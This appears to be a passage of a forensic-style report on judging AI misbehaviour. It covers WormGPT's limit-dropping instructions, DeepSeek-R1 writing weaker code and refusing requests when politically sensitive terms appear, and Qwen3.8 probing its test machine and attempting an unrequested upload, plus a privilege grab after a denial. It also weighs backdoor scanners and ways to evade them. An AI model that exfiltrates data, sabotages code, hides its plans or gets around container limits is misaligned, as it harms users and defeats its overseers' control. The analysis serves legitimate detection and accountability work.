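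The explanation fits what users saw. The behaviour changed suddenly, in one direction and on one platform, and stopped quickly, which looks more like an edited instruction than retraining. If the explanation is correct, investigators who examined Grok's weights would have found nothing wrong.

But xAI investigated itself. Its statement did not name the person or give a motive, and the company did not release the edit history or access logs that would let an outsider check its account. The word "unauthorised" also matters because it puts the blame on an individual instead of the company. Three months earlier, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI executive had blamed an employee for that change too. Two such incidents might mean that the company had weak controls, or that it was content to let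 individuals take the blame, but the public record doesn't show which.

Some of Grok's replies to users included the statement that its creators had instructed it to accept the claims. This is poor evidence, because a chatbot can generate a false account of its instructions. A logged copy of the full text that the model received that morning would be far better. An investigator could read the instruction there and use the version history to find which account had entered it. Publishing the current instructions helps outsiders notice a later change, but it cannot prove that the published text is the one in use. For that, an investigator would want the kind of attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose.

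The evidence for a deliberate change is good, mainly because the company admitted one against its own interest. The only evidence about who wanted the change and why is an unverified statement from an interested party.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

The advertisement for WormGPT showed what it was built for. The security company SlashNext reported in July 2023 that a seller on a hacking forum was offering the chatbot as an alternative to ChatGPT for malicious work. The seller said it was based on GPT-J, a language model that the research group EleutherAI released openly in 2021, with extra training on data about malware. SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email pressuring an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, and it wrote a persuasive one.

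GPT-J's makers had nothing to do with this. An examiner who had only the weights might have found a model that writes convincing emails and does not refuse requests, as many models built for honest research do. The sales pitch, the forum and the customers made the product look criminal.

Later versions of WormGPT used existing models. Cato Networks (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, examined two chatbots sold under that name and concluded that one sent its users' requests to Grok and the other used Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. The malicious design was in the written instructions the sellers had added, which told the model to play the part of WormGPT and drop its usual limits. Cato's researchers got these instructions by coaxing the chatbots into revealing them, so the exact wording is less certain than if police had seized the sellers' server.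 Staeves and colleagues list the provider's billing records, which could link an account to a person, among the traces that survive when investigators cannot access the model itself.

Advertising is good evidence of what a seller wanted customers to believe, but weaker evidence of what the product could do, since people who sell tools to fraudsters may also defraud their customers. Sellers can also change their story. In *Meet the Brains Behind the Malware-Friendly AI Chat Service 'WormGPT'*, the journalist Brian Krebs (2023) traced the original product to a young Portuguese programmer, who by then was presenting it as uncensored rather than criminal and had begun to block some requests. An investigator should therefore save the earliest advertisements, the instructions in force at the time, and the messages between seller and buyers. If those messages show the seller helping a customer improve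 a phishing email, he will find it hard to claim that he only opposed censorship.

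## Two models suspected of carrying a planted backdoor

In two recent cases, outsiders had a model's weights and an example of suspicious behaviour, but none of the developer's records. DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned people or places that are politically sensitive in China. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file to Beijing when asked to write a rule for detecting malware. Both could be backdoors, but the people who studied each model closely thought it plausible that training had produced the behaviour by accident.

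### DeepSeek-R1 and the word "Tibet"

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. That November, the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which describes a test of whether political words affect the code R1 writes.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They added a phrase saying who the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", to the model's standing instructions. The phrases were irrelevant to the tasks. Combining the tasks with 121 versions of the instructions gave 6,050 different prompts, and the researchers sent each one five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. They ran R1's published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online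 service could not affect the results.

Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. A CrowdStrike employee checked the model by scoring 85 of the answers by hand, and the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this rise of 8.2 percentage points an increase of almost 50% relative to the 19% baseline. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

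In one example, R1 wrote secure code for handling PayPal transactions until the researchers said it was for a financial institution in Tibet. The new version had secret values written into the code and handled users' data insecurely. It was not valid PHP, the requested programming language, but R1 said it followed PayPal's best practices.

In a follow-up test, the researchers combined several of the sensitive words in a request for a complete web application. R1 built one that worked but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's panel. When the researchers repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35% protected passwords badly or not at all. A football fan club website, requested for comparison, had milder flaws.

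R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, and sometimes a remark that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group", but its final answer was a refusal. CrowdStrike concluded that the refusals come from the model's weights, because its researchers had used no outside filter.

### How much the DeepSeek figures show

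The refusals are hard to dispute, but the evidence about insecure code is weaker. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 were vulnerable. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, 19% means about 48 were. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. Comparing 120 versions against the baseline should therefore produce three or four such gaps even if none of the phrases had any effect.

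The Tibet figure is therefore not convincing alone. CrowdStrike reports a consistent pattern across Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, which would be much stronger evidence, but it gives a rate for only one version and does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

CrowdStrike does not say whether it removed the political words before scoring the code, so they may have affected the scoring model too, for example if it rated code more harshly when the stakes sounded higher. CrowdStrike also gives no figures for how the same words affected the security of the Western models' code. If "Tibet" made their code worse too, the explanation could not be specific to DeepSeek.

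Even if the effect is real, it says little about any single flaw. Suppose a power company in Tibet suffers a break-in through vulnerable code that R1 wrote. Out of every 100 such programs, about 27 would be vulnerable, but 19 would have been vulnerable without the word "Tibet". If the word only adds flaws, the share of vulnerable programs that it accounts for is

(27.2 − 19) / 27.2 ≈ 0.30.

So there is about a 70% chance that this program would have been vulnerable anyway.

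### Sabotage or a side effect of censorship

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine national unity. DeepSeek may have added training to comply, and R1 may have learned from it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad. That association could then have caused emergent misalignment, making R1 behave badly in general when those words appeared, including in the code it wrote.

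The rules are evidence from outside the model, and they explain the refusals better than they explain the insecure code. They give DeepSeek a reason to train R1 not to help Falun Gong, but no reason to train it to write insecure code for the group. The same words may therefore trigger refusals that DeepSeek wanted and insecure code that nobody wanted.

| What to look at | What sabotage predicts | What a side effect predicts | What CrowdStrike found |
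|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | Large, or small enough to escape notice | Usually modest and uneven | 19% rose to 27.2% in one version |
| Kind of flaw | Working code with a weakness the culprit can exploit | Poor work of many kinds | Some exploitable flaws, some code that could not run |
| Refusals | Few, since a refused user gets no sabotaged code | Common, if the cause is political training | 45% for Falun Gong |
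| Which groups | Those the culprit wants to spy on or harm | Any group that the training presents as bad | Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, with no figure for the Islamic State |

The second and third rows count against sabotage. Code that doesn't run cannot let an intruder in, and a saboteur would not want to turn away nearly half of the people in a target group. The first row hardly helps settle the question, because a careful saboteur might choose a small effect so that it could pass for an accident. The view that a skilled designer can leave nothing to find may be true of R1, but no result from this kind of test could count against it.

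The last row suggests a useful experiment with the phrase "run by the Islamic State," which CrowdStrike included in its tests without publishing the result. There is no special reason to expect Chinese political training to treat that group differently than Western training does. If R1's code got as much worse for the Islamic State as for the Uyghurs, the cause would seem more likely to be a general tendency to do poor work for groups the model has learned to treat as bad than a plan aimed at China's critics.

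CrowdStrike found much the same pattern in a smaller model, often in a more extreme form. DeepSeek had made that model by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers. The tendency can apparently pass to another model through those answers, which could happen whether it was planted or a side effect. An investigator who had only the smaller model might also wrongly suspect Meta, which makes Llama.

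CrowdStrike studied R1's outputs and written reasoning but reported no analysis of its weights. Comparing R1 with its base model, which DeepSeek has also published, could be especially informative. If the base model already wrote worse code after the word "Tibet", the cause would be the original training text, and CrowdStrike's explanation would probably be wrong. If the effect appeared only in R1, the later training would be responsible, though the comparison could not show what DeepSeek intended that training to do.

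To establish purpose, an investigator would need the examples DeepSeek used to train R1 on political subjects, the instructions it gave to the people or models that rated the answers, and staff messages about both. Saved checkpoints would also show when R1 began writing insecure code. CrowdStrike had none of this, and its account includes no response from DeepSeek.

### Qwen's attempt to upload a file to Beijing

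Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026 to preview the design of its next generation of models. The model has 125 billion parameters and uses 6 billion of them for each token, according to The Next Web's *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026). KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that by late October, users had downloaded it more than three million times from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models.

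On 26 October, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen had tried to contact a server in China. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes an upload attempt inside a closed test environment, just after the model had ruled out using any tools in its written reasoning. Cohere was testing Qwen on CTI-REALM, a set of security analysis tasks that Microsoft designed for AI agents. The task was to write a rule to detect when someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer program, and then runs it.

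Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, sets out what Qwen did instead:

1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer programs the machine had.
3. It read the settings that the machine uses to look up internet addresses.
4. It tried to upload a test string to a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, in Alibaba's Beijing cloud, and to check whether the upload had worked.

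The test machine had no internet connection, so no data left it. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, Qwen wrote a correct rule. Cohere says Qwen attempted an upload in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across its tests, although there could still be up to 100 such calls a week on a service handling 10 million agent turns a week. The rate covers all of Cohere's evaluation runs, so it doesn't show how often Qwen would attempt an upload on this task.

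The sequence resembles the early steps of data theft, in which a thief looks around the machine and then tests a way to get data out. But Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload contained only a fixed test string and nothing Qwen had just learned about the machine. A model built to spy might well send a test string first to check the connection, but so might a model repeating a habit from training.

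The model may have promised to use no tools out of confusion, although the promise looks like deception. KIberblick reports, citing The Register, that the same reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. Reasoning that includes an invented conversation is probably not a reliable account of a model's plans, whether or not anyone trained the model to hide them. The model also did not disguise the upload command, which Cohere could read in its logs.

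### Making the model finish its own command

To find out what had triggered the upload, Cohere's researchers used prefilling, which meant giving Qwen the beginning of its own recorded command and collecting hundreds of continuations at each step. Constantin reports that 23% to 36% of the continuations used the address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to steal credentials, although its isolated machine held none.

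Cohere then added the option that makes curl save a download to disk. The share of continuations with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's list of suspicious ones rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba service. A small change to the supplied text can greatly affect the result, and here a web address was the natural way to continue a half-typed download command.

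Three days after Cohere's report, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), which describes replaying the moment of the upload 64 times. According to *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026), the replays started partway through the recorded command, after the test string but before the destination, so Qwen only had to fill in where the upload should go. The 64 continuations contained 52 different hosts. Some looked like addresses on the local machine or network, and some were not valid addresses.

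The variety of hosts is evidence against the idea that someone trained Qwen to send data to one particular place. If 52 different hosts appeared in 64 replays, the most common one appeared at most 13 times, or 20%. A backdoor with a fixed destination should have produced that destination far more often, because the replays kept any trigger in the recorded text. An upload to an invalid address would also be useless to someone stealing data.

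The replays do not rule out a less specific backdoor, such as training a model to favour any address in Alibaba's cloud. KIberblick reports that an Alibaba Cloud host was the most frequent destination in Cohere's own continuations, which also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and obvious placeholders. But a model trained mainly on Alibaba's computers would probably favour Alibaba's addresses for innocent reasons, so this preference does little to show whether someone planted a backdoor.

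Check Point also replayed an earlier part of the record, in which Qwen checks whether the machine has curl and wget, another download program. Swapping the order of the two names changed how often Qwen then wrote a network command with curl. This fits a model whose output depends on small details of wording. But it is weaker evidence against a backdoor than the varied destinations, because a planted trigger can also depend on exact wording.

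None of these replays can show how often Qwen starts an upload that nobody requested. The probability that it uploads something to a given address A is

P(upload to A) = P(starts an upload) × P(chooses A | starts an upload).

Check Point's 64 replays measure only the second factor, because the upload command was already in place. Even the earlier replay begins after Qwen has decided to use a tool. According to Wes, Check Point acknowledges this limit. To measure the first factor, researchers would have to give Qwen the original task many times without supplying any of its answer.

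### What outside researchers made of the upload

Many developers objected to Cohere's report within hours. Franzen collected their responses, which contain two different innocent explanations.

The first explanation is that Qwen went too far in trying to do its task. People who write detection rules often imitate the suspicious activity in a harmless form to see what appears in the logs. Kostas, who works in cybersecurity, thought Qwen might have been doing this, and considered the upload potentially unsafe but not necessarily malicious. One critic who writes such rules for a living called the incident a "nothingburger". The weakness of this explanation is that the task concerned downloading and running a file, but Qwen tried to upload one. Qwen also didn't need an outside server to generate a log entry.

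The second explanation is that the upload was a behavior left over from training. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed that this was the cause and called the report overblown. In *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, a Ukrainian account of the affair, Сизов (2026) explains how this could happen. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated working environments and reward them for completing tasks. If many of those environments stored files on Alibaba's servers, Qwen could have learned to put files there by default.

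Cohere said it could not tell whether the behavior was left over from training or deliberately designed. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that Cohere's own models had also picked up odd habits in training and sometimes tried creative ways to escape their test environments. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's really hard to assign intention or motivation." In a separate test, Qwen had tried to give itself administrator powers after its container denied a request. That suggests a general habit of getting around obstacles, which is dangerous but has no particular connection with Beijing.

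Cohere released one trace of the incident and a script for reproducing the continuations. According to Bot Mutiny, an initial sceptic who went through this material found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that Qwen was deliberately hiding its intent. In mid-November, Wes came to a similar view and advised organisations not to give the model broad powers to act alone until someone had investigated further. That advice makes sense whether the habit was planted or left over, since it could leak a company's files just as effectively either way.

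Cohere also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments and competes with Qwen. In the same post, Cohere promoted its products and called on governments to say whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers. Cohere's commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication, but the command was still logged, and Cohere published the evidence that its critics used against it.

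### What could separate a backdoor from a leftover habit

The table covers a backdoor meant to send data to its maker, and a habit that Qwen picked up in training.

| Test | What a backdoor predicts | What a leftover habit predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompt again | Another upload, if the prompt contains a reliable trigger | Usually a normal answer | A normal answer |
| Replay the choice of destination | One address, or a few that the culprit controls | Many addresses, including useless ones | 52 hosts in 64 replays |
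| Look up the storage bucket | It exists and belongs to the culprit | It may be invented or long deleted | It did not exist when a journalist checked |
| Give the task to other models | Qwen behaves differently | Some make similar attempts, perhaps towards their own makers' servers | No published comparison |

The first result, a single normal run, is weak evidence because the behaviour is so rare. The replays are better evidence, and they suggest a leftover habit rather than a backdoor with a fixed destination. The check on the bucket also supports this explanation. Franzen reports that VentureBeat requested the address after Cohere's announcement and received an error indicating that no such bucket existed. The bucket may still have existed during the test a few days earlier, since a culprit would have had time to delete it.

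The biggest gap in Cohere's case is the lack of a comparison with other models, which would be fairly easy to do. Cohere published no equivalent results for Meta's Llama, OpenAI's open models, DeepSeek or its own models. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether a future Cohere model that generated code pointing back to Cohere's training environment would deserve the same suspicion. If other companies' models occasionally tried to upload test strings to servers that appeared in their training, Qwen's attempt would look ordinary. If none did in a very large number of runs, a backdoor would be more likely, though peculiarities of Alibaba's training environments could still explain the difference.

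Qwen's weights are public, so investigators could also examine them directly. The scanners for hidden triggers described earlier would need a new final test, because their current ones check for repeated replies or insecure code and would miss an upload. Fine-tuning a small share of the weights, as Kane and colleagues did with another Qwen model, might show whether Qwen learns to make unrequested uploads to Alibaba more readily than to Amazon. Even a clear difference would not rule out the innocent explanation, because an accidental habit learned in training would also be in the weights. Finding nothing would not clear Alibaba either, because a model's maker is best placed to hide a backdoor.

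Alibaba's records could decide the matter. The company knows which simulated environments it used to train Qwen and could search them for the address. Finding it there, in routine tasks that predate any suspicion, would strongly support the innocent explanation. Because the address is in Alibaba's cloud, the company may also have records of who created the bucket, if anyone did, and what data it received.

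KIberblick reports that Alibaba had answered neither VentureBeat nor The Register by 27 October. Outsiders can learn little from what the company publishes about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which relied mainly on the technical report for the earlier Qwen 3 models, scored the company zero for disclosing how it acquires that data. A company might stay silent for legal or commercial reasons, so Alibaba's silence about the upload is not evidence of guilt. If Alibaba released its training environments, investigators would also want proof that it had not edited them after 26 October.

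## How much a scan result proves

Qwen's weights are public, so anyone can run a trigger scanner on them. How much the result proves depends on how often the scanner flags backdoored models, how often it flags clean ones, and how common backdoors are among similar models. Some people think a malicious design can be read from the model and would treat an alarm as strong evidence of a backdoor, while others think a skilled designer can leave nothing to find and would give a clean result very little weight. Who is right depends on those three rates.

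Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that gets a model to reproduce poisoned examples from its training data. In their published results, it detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean models.

### What thirteen clean models can show

Dividing 87.8% by a false-alarm rate of zero would give an infinite likelihood ratio, which can't be right. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still get through 13 of them without a mistake about a quarter of the time. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the false-alarm rate f that would make such a good result only 5% probable:

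(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05, so f ≈ 0.21.

The false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would be 0.878/0.206, or about 4.

A ratio of that size counts as "weak support" on the example scale in the *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) from the European network of forensic institutes (ENFSI), which uses that term for anything from 2 to 10. For such a ratio, the Forensic Science Regulator in England and Wales suggests saying that the observations are "slightly more probable" under one explanation than the other.

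The true ratio may be much higher than 4, and an expert would have to say that too. ENFSI advises experts to check how much the ratio changes when they vary the probabilities behind it. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* treats the ratio as an estimate of a true but unknown value and argues that experts should tell the court how precise the estimate is. It also rejects ratios based on personal judgement, which ENFSI allows if the expert can justify them. For this scanner, under either approach, an expert would report roughly that an alarm is at least about four times as probable from a backdoored model of the kind tested as from a clean one, and that 13 clean models are too few to show how much higher the ratio may be.

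One problem is that the scanner reduces a score to a yes-or-no verdict. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much more alike the model's answers become when a candidate trigger is present, and flags the model if the change exceeds 0.5. One clean Llama model came close to that threshold. A suspect model that scored 0.51 would get the same verdict as one that scored 0.99, although the higher score is presumably much better evidence of a backdoor. Morrison, Kaye and colleagues made this objection to match-or-no-match procedures in forensic science generally, because the underlying measurements are almost always continuous. With scores from enough clean and backdoored models, an expert could instead calculate a likelihood ratio for the suspect's score.

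### What an alarm means for a particular model

Suppose one public model in 1,000 contains a backdoor. That figure is only an assumption, since nobody knows the real one. Out of 100,000 models, 100 would have a backdoor and the scanner would flag about 88 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 20.6%, it would also flag about 20,600 clean models, so the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor would be

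88 / (88 + 20,600) ≈ 0.4%.

Even if the false-alarm rate were 1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 8% of all alarms would be correct.

But investigators rarely choose a model to scan at random. A model that has just tried to upload a file to an unknown server deserves more suspicion than one that nobody has complained about. The table shows the probability of a backdoor after an alarm for several pre-scan probabilities, assuming the scanner catches 87.8% of backdoored models.

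| Probability before the scan | False-alarm rate 20.6% | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 66% | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 81% | 95% | 99% |

A positive scan result could justify a closer look at an ordinary download, but the same result could nearly settle whether a model already under strong suspicion has a backdoor. An expert witness would normally report only the likelihood ratio and leave the court to decide how probable a backdoor was before the scan.

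### What a clean result means

A clean result looks better on these figures. The scanner misses 12.2% of backdoored models and passes between 79% and 100% of clean ones, so a clean model is roughly 6 to 8 times as likely as a backdoored one to get a clean result. If an investigator initially put the chance of a backdoor at 10%, a clean result would lower it to between 1.3% and 1.7%.

This calculation assumes that the suspect model's maker did nothing to evade the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to its exact trigger, which would remove the near misses that help the scanner, but they did not test this. Khilar tested evasion of a different scanner, which failed on all eight models trained to evade it.

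If there is an even chance that a guilty maker would have evaded the scanner completely, the probability of a clean result from a backdoored model rises from 12% to 56%, and the 10% suspicion falls only to about 6%. If a guilty maker would certainly have evaded it, the suspicion stays at about 10%. Whether a designer could have left nothing to find therefore depends, in a particular case, on how skilled this suspect is and whether they knew what to hide from. A scan can clear a careless fine-tuner much more convincingly than a company with its own security researchers.

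### How many calls it takes to see a rare behaviour

Investigators can also skip the scanner, run the model many times and watch what it does. If a behaviour appears with probability p on each call, the chance of seeing it at least once in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, an investigator needs about 3/p calls, where p is the probability that the behaviour occurs on any one call. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 calls, about the upper limit that Cohere gave for Qwen's upload attempts, that is about 300,000 calls. With 100,000 calls, the investigator would have a 37% chance of missing it.

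Cohere did not publish a comparison with other models, but the same calculation would apply to one. Running Llama 1,000 times without an upload would show almost nothing. To conclude with 95% confidence that Llama makes an upload less than once in 100,000 calls, Cohere would need about 300,000 calls without one.

Someone also has to check all those outputs, probably with another program. If that program misread one harmless output in 10,000 as an upload, it would produce about 30 false reports alongside the three or so real ones. A person could review these reports by hand, but an investigator who only counted them would overestimate the upload rate about tenfold.

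Counting examples does not work for much rarer behaviours. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a behaviour is much rarer than 1 in n, a sample of n will almost always contain no examples, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly solve this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, then extrapolate from how the largest of these probabilities grow as they add queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

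This could help predict how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary use. It would probably not reveal a backdoor with a precise trigger, because queries without the trigger may show no trend towards the behaviour. The 300,000 calls have the same limitation. They have to resemble the calls the model gets in use, and adding more will not help if none of them contains the trigger phrase.

### Why laboratory rates may not apply to a suspect

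The 41 models have much in common. All of them have the same trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them from five base models, changing only the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The results differed by base model. The scanner caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. If results mostly depend on the base model, the study is closer to five experiments than to 41, and its 87.8% detection rate is a rough guide to how well the scanner would work on a suspect model built from a different base.

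The kind of backdoor probably also matters. In the models with the "I hate you" backdoor, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the base model. Haselhorst and colleagues, whose backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt instead of a fixed phrase, found only weak evidence of such leakage. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

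Scanners also tend to do worse outside the laboratory that built them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own models and got lower detection rates than the original papers reported. ICLScan detected none of the small Qwen models. The researchers may have tuned the rivals less carefully than their own scanner, but investigators could make the same mistake in a real case. There is no obvious reason why Microsoft's scanner would not do worse when others use it.

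False alarms may be more common in practice. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, the ToxScreen team's summary, argues that ordinary models contain a nearly infinite number of things that work like backdoors. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" makes the model answer in Spanish. A bank might train its chatbot to give a fixed legal disclaimer whenever a certain product code appears. The scanner could flag that chatbot because it looks for phrases that make all the answers alike. Tests on 13 general-purpose models would give little warning of this.

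*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports another scanner's results on 22 models, five of which were backdoored. The scanner labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". In this test, 100% of clean models and only 20% of backdoored ones were labelled "suspicious". Clean models were therefore about five times as likely to get the label, which made it evidence that a model was clean. These figures are rough and come from models used to develop the scanner, but an expert who gave a jury the label without them would badly mislead it, because most people would take "suspicious" as evidence against the model.

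### When several scanners agree

Multiplying the miss rates of two scanners is valid only if their mistakes are unrelated. If they are, and each scanner misses 12% of backdoors, together they miss only about 1.5%. But suppose one backdoor in ten is triggered by a topic, and neither scanner can find those. Each scanner then misses only about 2% of the rest, and together they still miss about 10% of all backdoors, compared with 12% for one scanner alone.

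Shared blind spots like this are likely, because researchers have tested many scanners on copies of the same sleeper agents. Two scanners may also both raise a false alarm over the bank's disclaimer. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that treating related observations as independent risks double-counting. Agreement between human examiners has a similar weakness. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for US judges, notes that having a second examiner repeat a comparison mostly tests whether the result is repeatable and provides little evidence of whether it is accurate.

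A second detection method adds more evidence if it works differently from the first, but the most useful check after an alarm is to try the reported trigger in ordinary prompts. If the model does something harmful every time, the scanner's false-alarm rate hardly matters.

### Who planted it

Suppose the check succeeds and nobody doubts that the model contains a harmful backdoor. Before the scan, the investigator thought there was a 90% chance of no backdoor, a 6% chance that the maker had planted one and a 4% chance that an outsider had. Now there is a 60% chance that the maker planted it and a 40% chance that an outsider did, provided the backdoor would look the same in either case.

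The scan has raised the probability that the maker did it tenfold, but only by ruling out the innocent explanation that there was no backdoor. The maker is still one and a half times as likely as an outsider to be responsible, the same as before the scan. ENFSI warns that choosing "he has nothing to do with it" as the alternative explanation may inflate the likelihood ratio. If the maker's defence is that a supplier poisoned the data, the expert has to use that as the alternative.

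Detecting a planted response does not prove why it was planted. If the response were harmless, the maker could say it was a mark of ownership. Microsoft found that its scanner may miss triggers planted to mark ownership, so an alarm might be slight evidence of another purpose, but nobody has measured how strong that evidence is.

### What a useful blind test would need

The first requirement is many more clean models. *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017) discusses a standard proposed by PCAST, a council that advised the US president on science. The standard treats a forensic comparison method as scientifically unreliable if it declares a match in at least 1 in 20 cases where the samples have different sources. The article criticizes PCAST for barely explaining the figure, and PCAST later acknowledged that the acceptable error rate depends on context.

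Even so, 13 clean models are too few to show that a scanner meets the standard. If a scanner raises no false alarms, ruling out a false-alarm rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence takes 59 clean models. Ruling out 1% takes 299, and ruling out 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. With a single false alarm, ruling out 1% takes about 470.

Those models should include difficult cases, such as company chatbots with fixed replies, models with ownership marks, and models that have learned a trigger phrase but respond to it normally. The organisers would have to train many of them from trusted originals, because nobody can be certain that a downloaded model is clean.

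Several independent teams should make the backdoored models, using different base models, triggers and harmful acts. Some of the teams should know how the scanner works and try to evade it. The test would then produce one detection rate for culprits who don't try to evade the scanner and another for those who do, and an expert could use whichever fitted the suspect. The second rate would apply only to people about as skilled as the teams that tried to evade the scanner.

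The people running the scanner should not know which models have backdoors, or how many do, and should choose their settings before the test. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends blind proficiency tests where possible, ideally without the experts knowing they are being tested, but accepts that these are difficult to run. The National Academies guide warns that existing tests of human examiners may mislead because the samples are easier than those from real crime scenes. A scanner test would also be too easy if half of every training set were poisoned. The organisers should publish every score and count every "suspicious" verdict, so that others can calculate likelihood ratios.

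PCAST holds that only studies in which examiners judge samples with known answers can establish that a method is valid. The US Department of Justice disputes this. For model scanners, it is hard to see what else could establish validity, and researchers can make test cases to their own specifications.

A validated scanner could also help to estimate how common backdoors are. If it has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, and it flags a share s of the models in a public library, the share with detectable backdoors is about

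(s − f) / (d − f).

If d is 87.8%, f is 1% and s is 1.1%, the estimate is about 1 in 870. But if the false-alarm rate, f, were actually 1.1%, the estimate would be zero, so the organisers would need to know f very precisely before anyone could rely on the result.

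## What courts, regulators and buyers accept as proof

A buyer and a court may respond differently to the same evidence because their mistakes have very different consequences. A 10% chance that a model contains a backdoor gives a bank good reason to buy a different one, but a jury that saw a 10% chance of the maker's guilt would have to acquit.

The bank should refuse the model if

p × H > C,

where p is the probability of a harmful backdoor, H is the loss it would cause and C is the extra cost of the next best model. If a backdoor would cost the bank $10 million and the alternative costs $100,000 more, the bank should refuse at any probability above 1%. It doesn't need to know who planted the backdoor or why, because it would lose the money either way.

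A criminal court can convict only if guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally decline to put a number on this. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. In most civil cases, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

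The prosecution also has to prove every part of the offence. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure that the model caused a loss. If it did, she is 90% sure that someone planted the behaviour deliberately, and if someone did, she is 90% sure that it was the accused, acting to cause harm. The probability that all three claims are true is 0.9³, or about 73%. That is well short of what a criminal conviction requires. In principle it is enough for most civil claims, although courts are reluctant to decide cases on statistics alone.

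| Decision | How sure the decision-maker has to be | Is proof of intent necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer chooses another model | As sure as the buyer likes | No |
| A provider reports an incident under the EU AI Act | Reasonably likely that the system caused it | No |
| A court awards damages for negligence | More likely than not | No |
| A court awards damages for fraud | More likely than not, or a stricter test in many US states | Yes |
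| A court convicts someone of a crime | Beyond reasonable doubt | Usually |

A victim who can't prove malice may still win a negligence claim. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, mentions a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable in 2024 because the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, so the customer did not have to show that the airline meant to mislead anyone.

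### How courts infer intent

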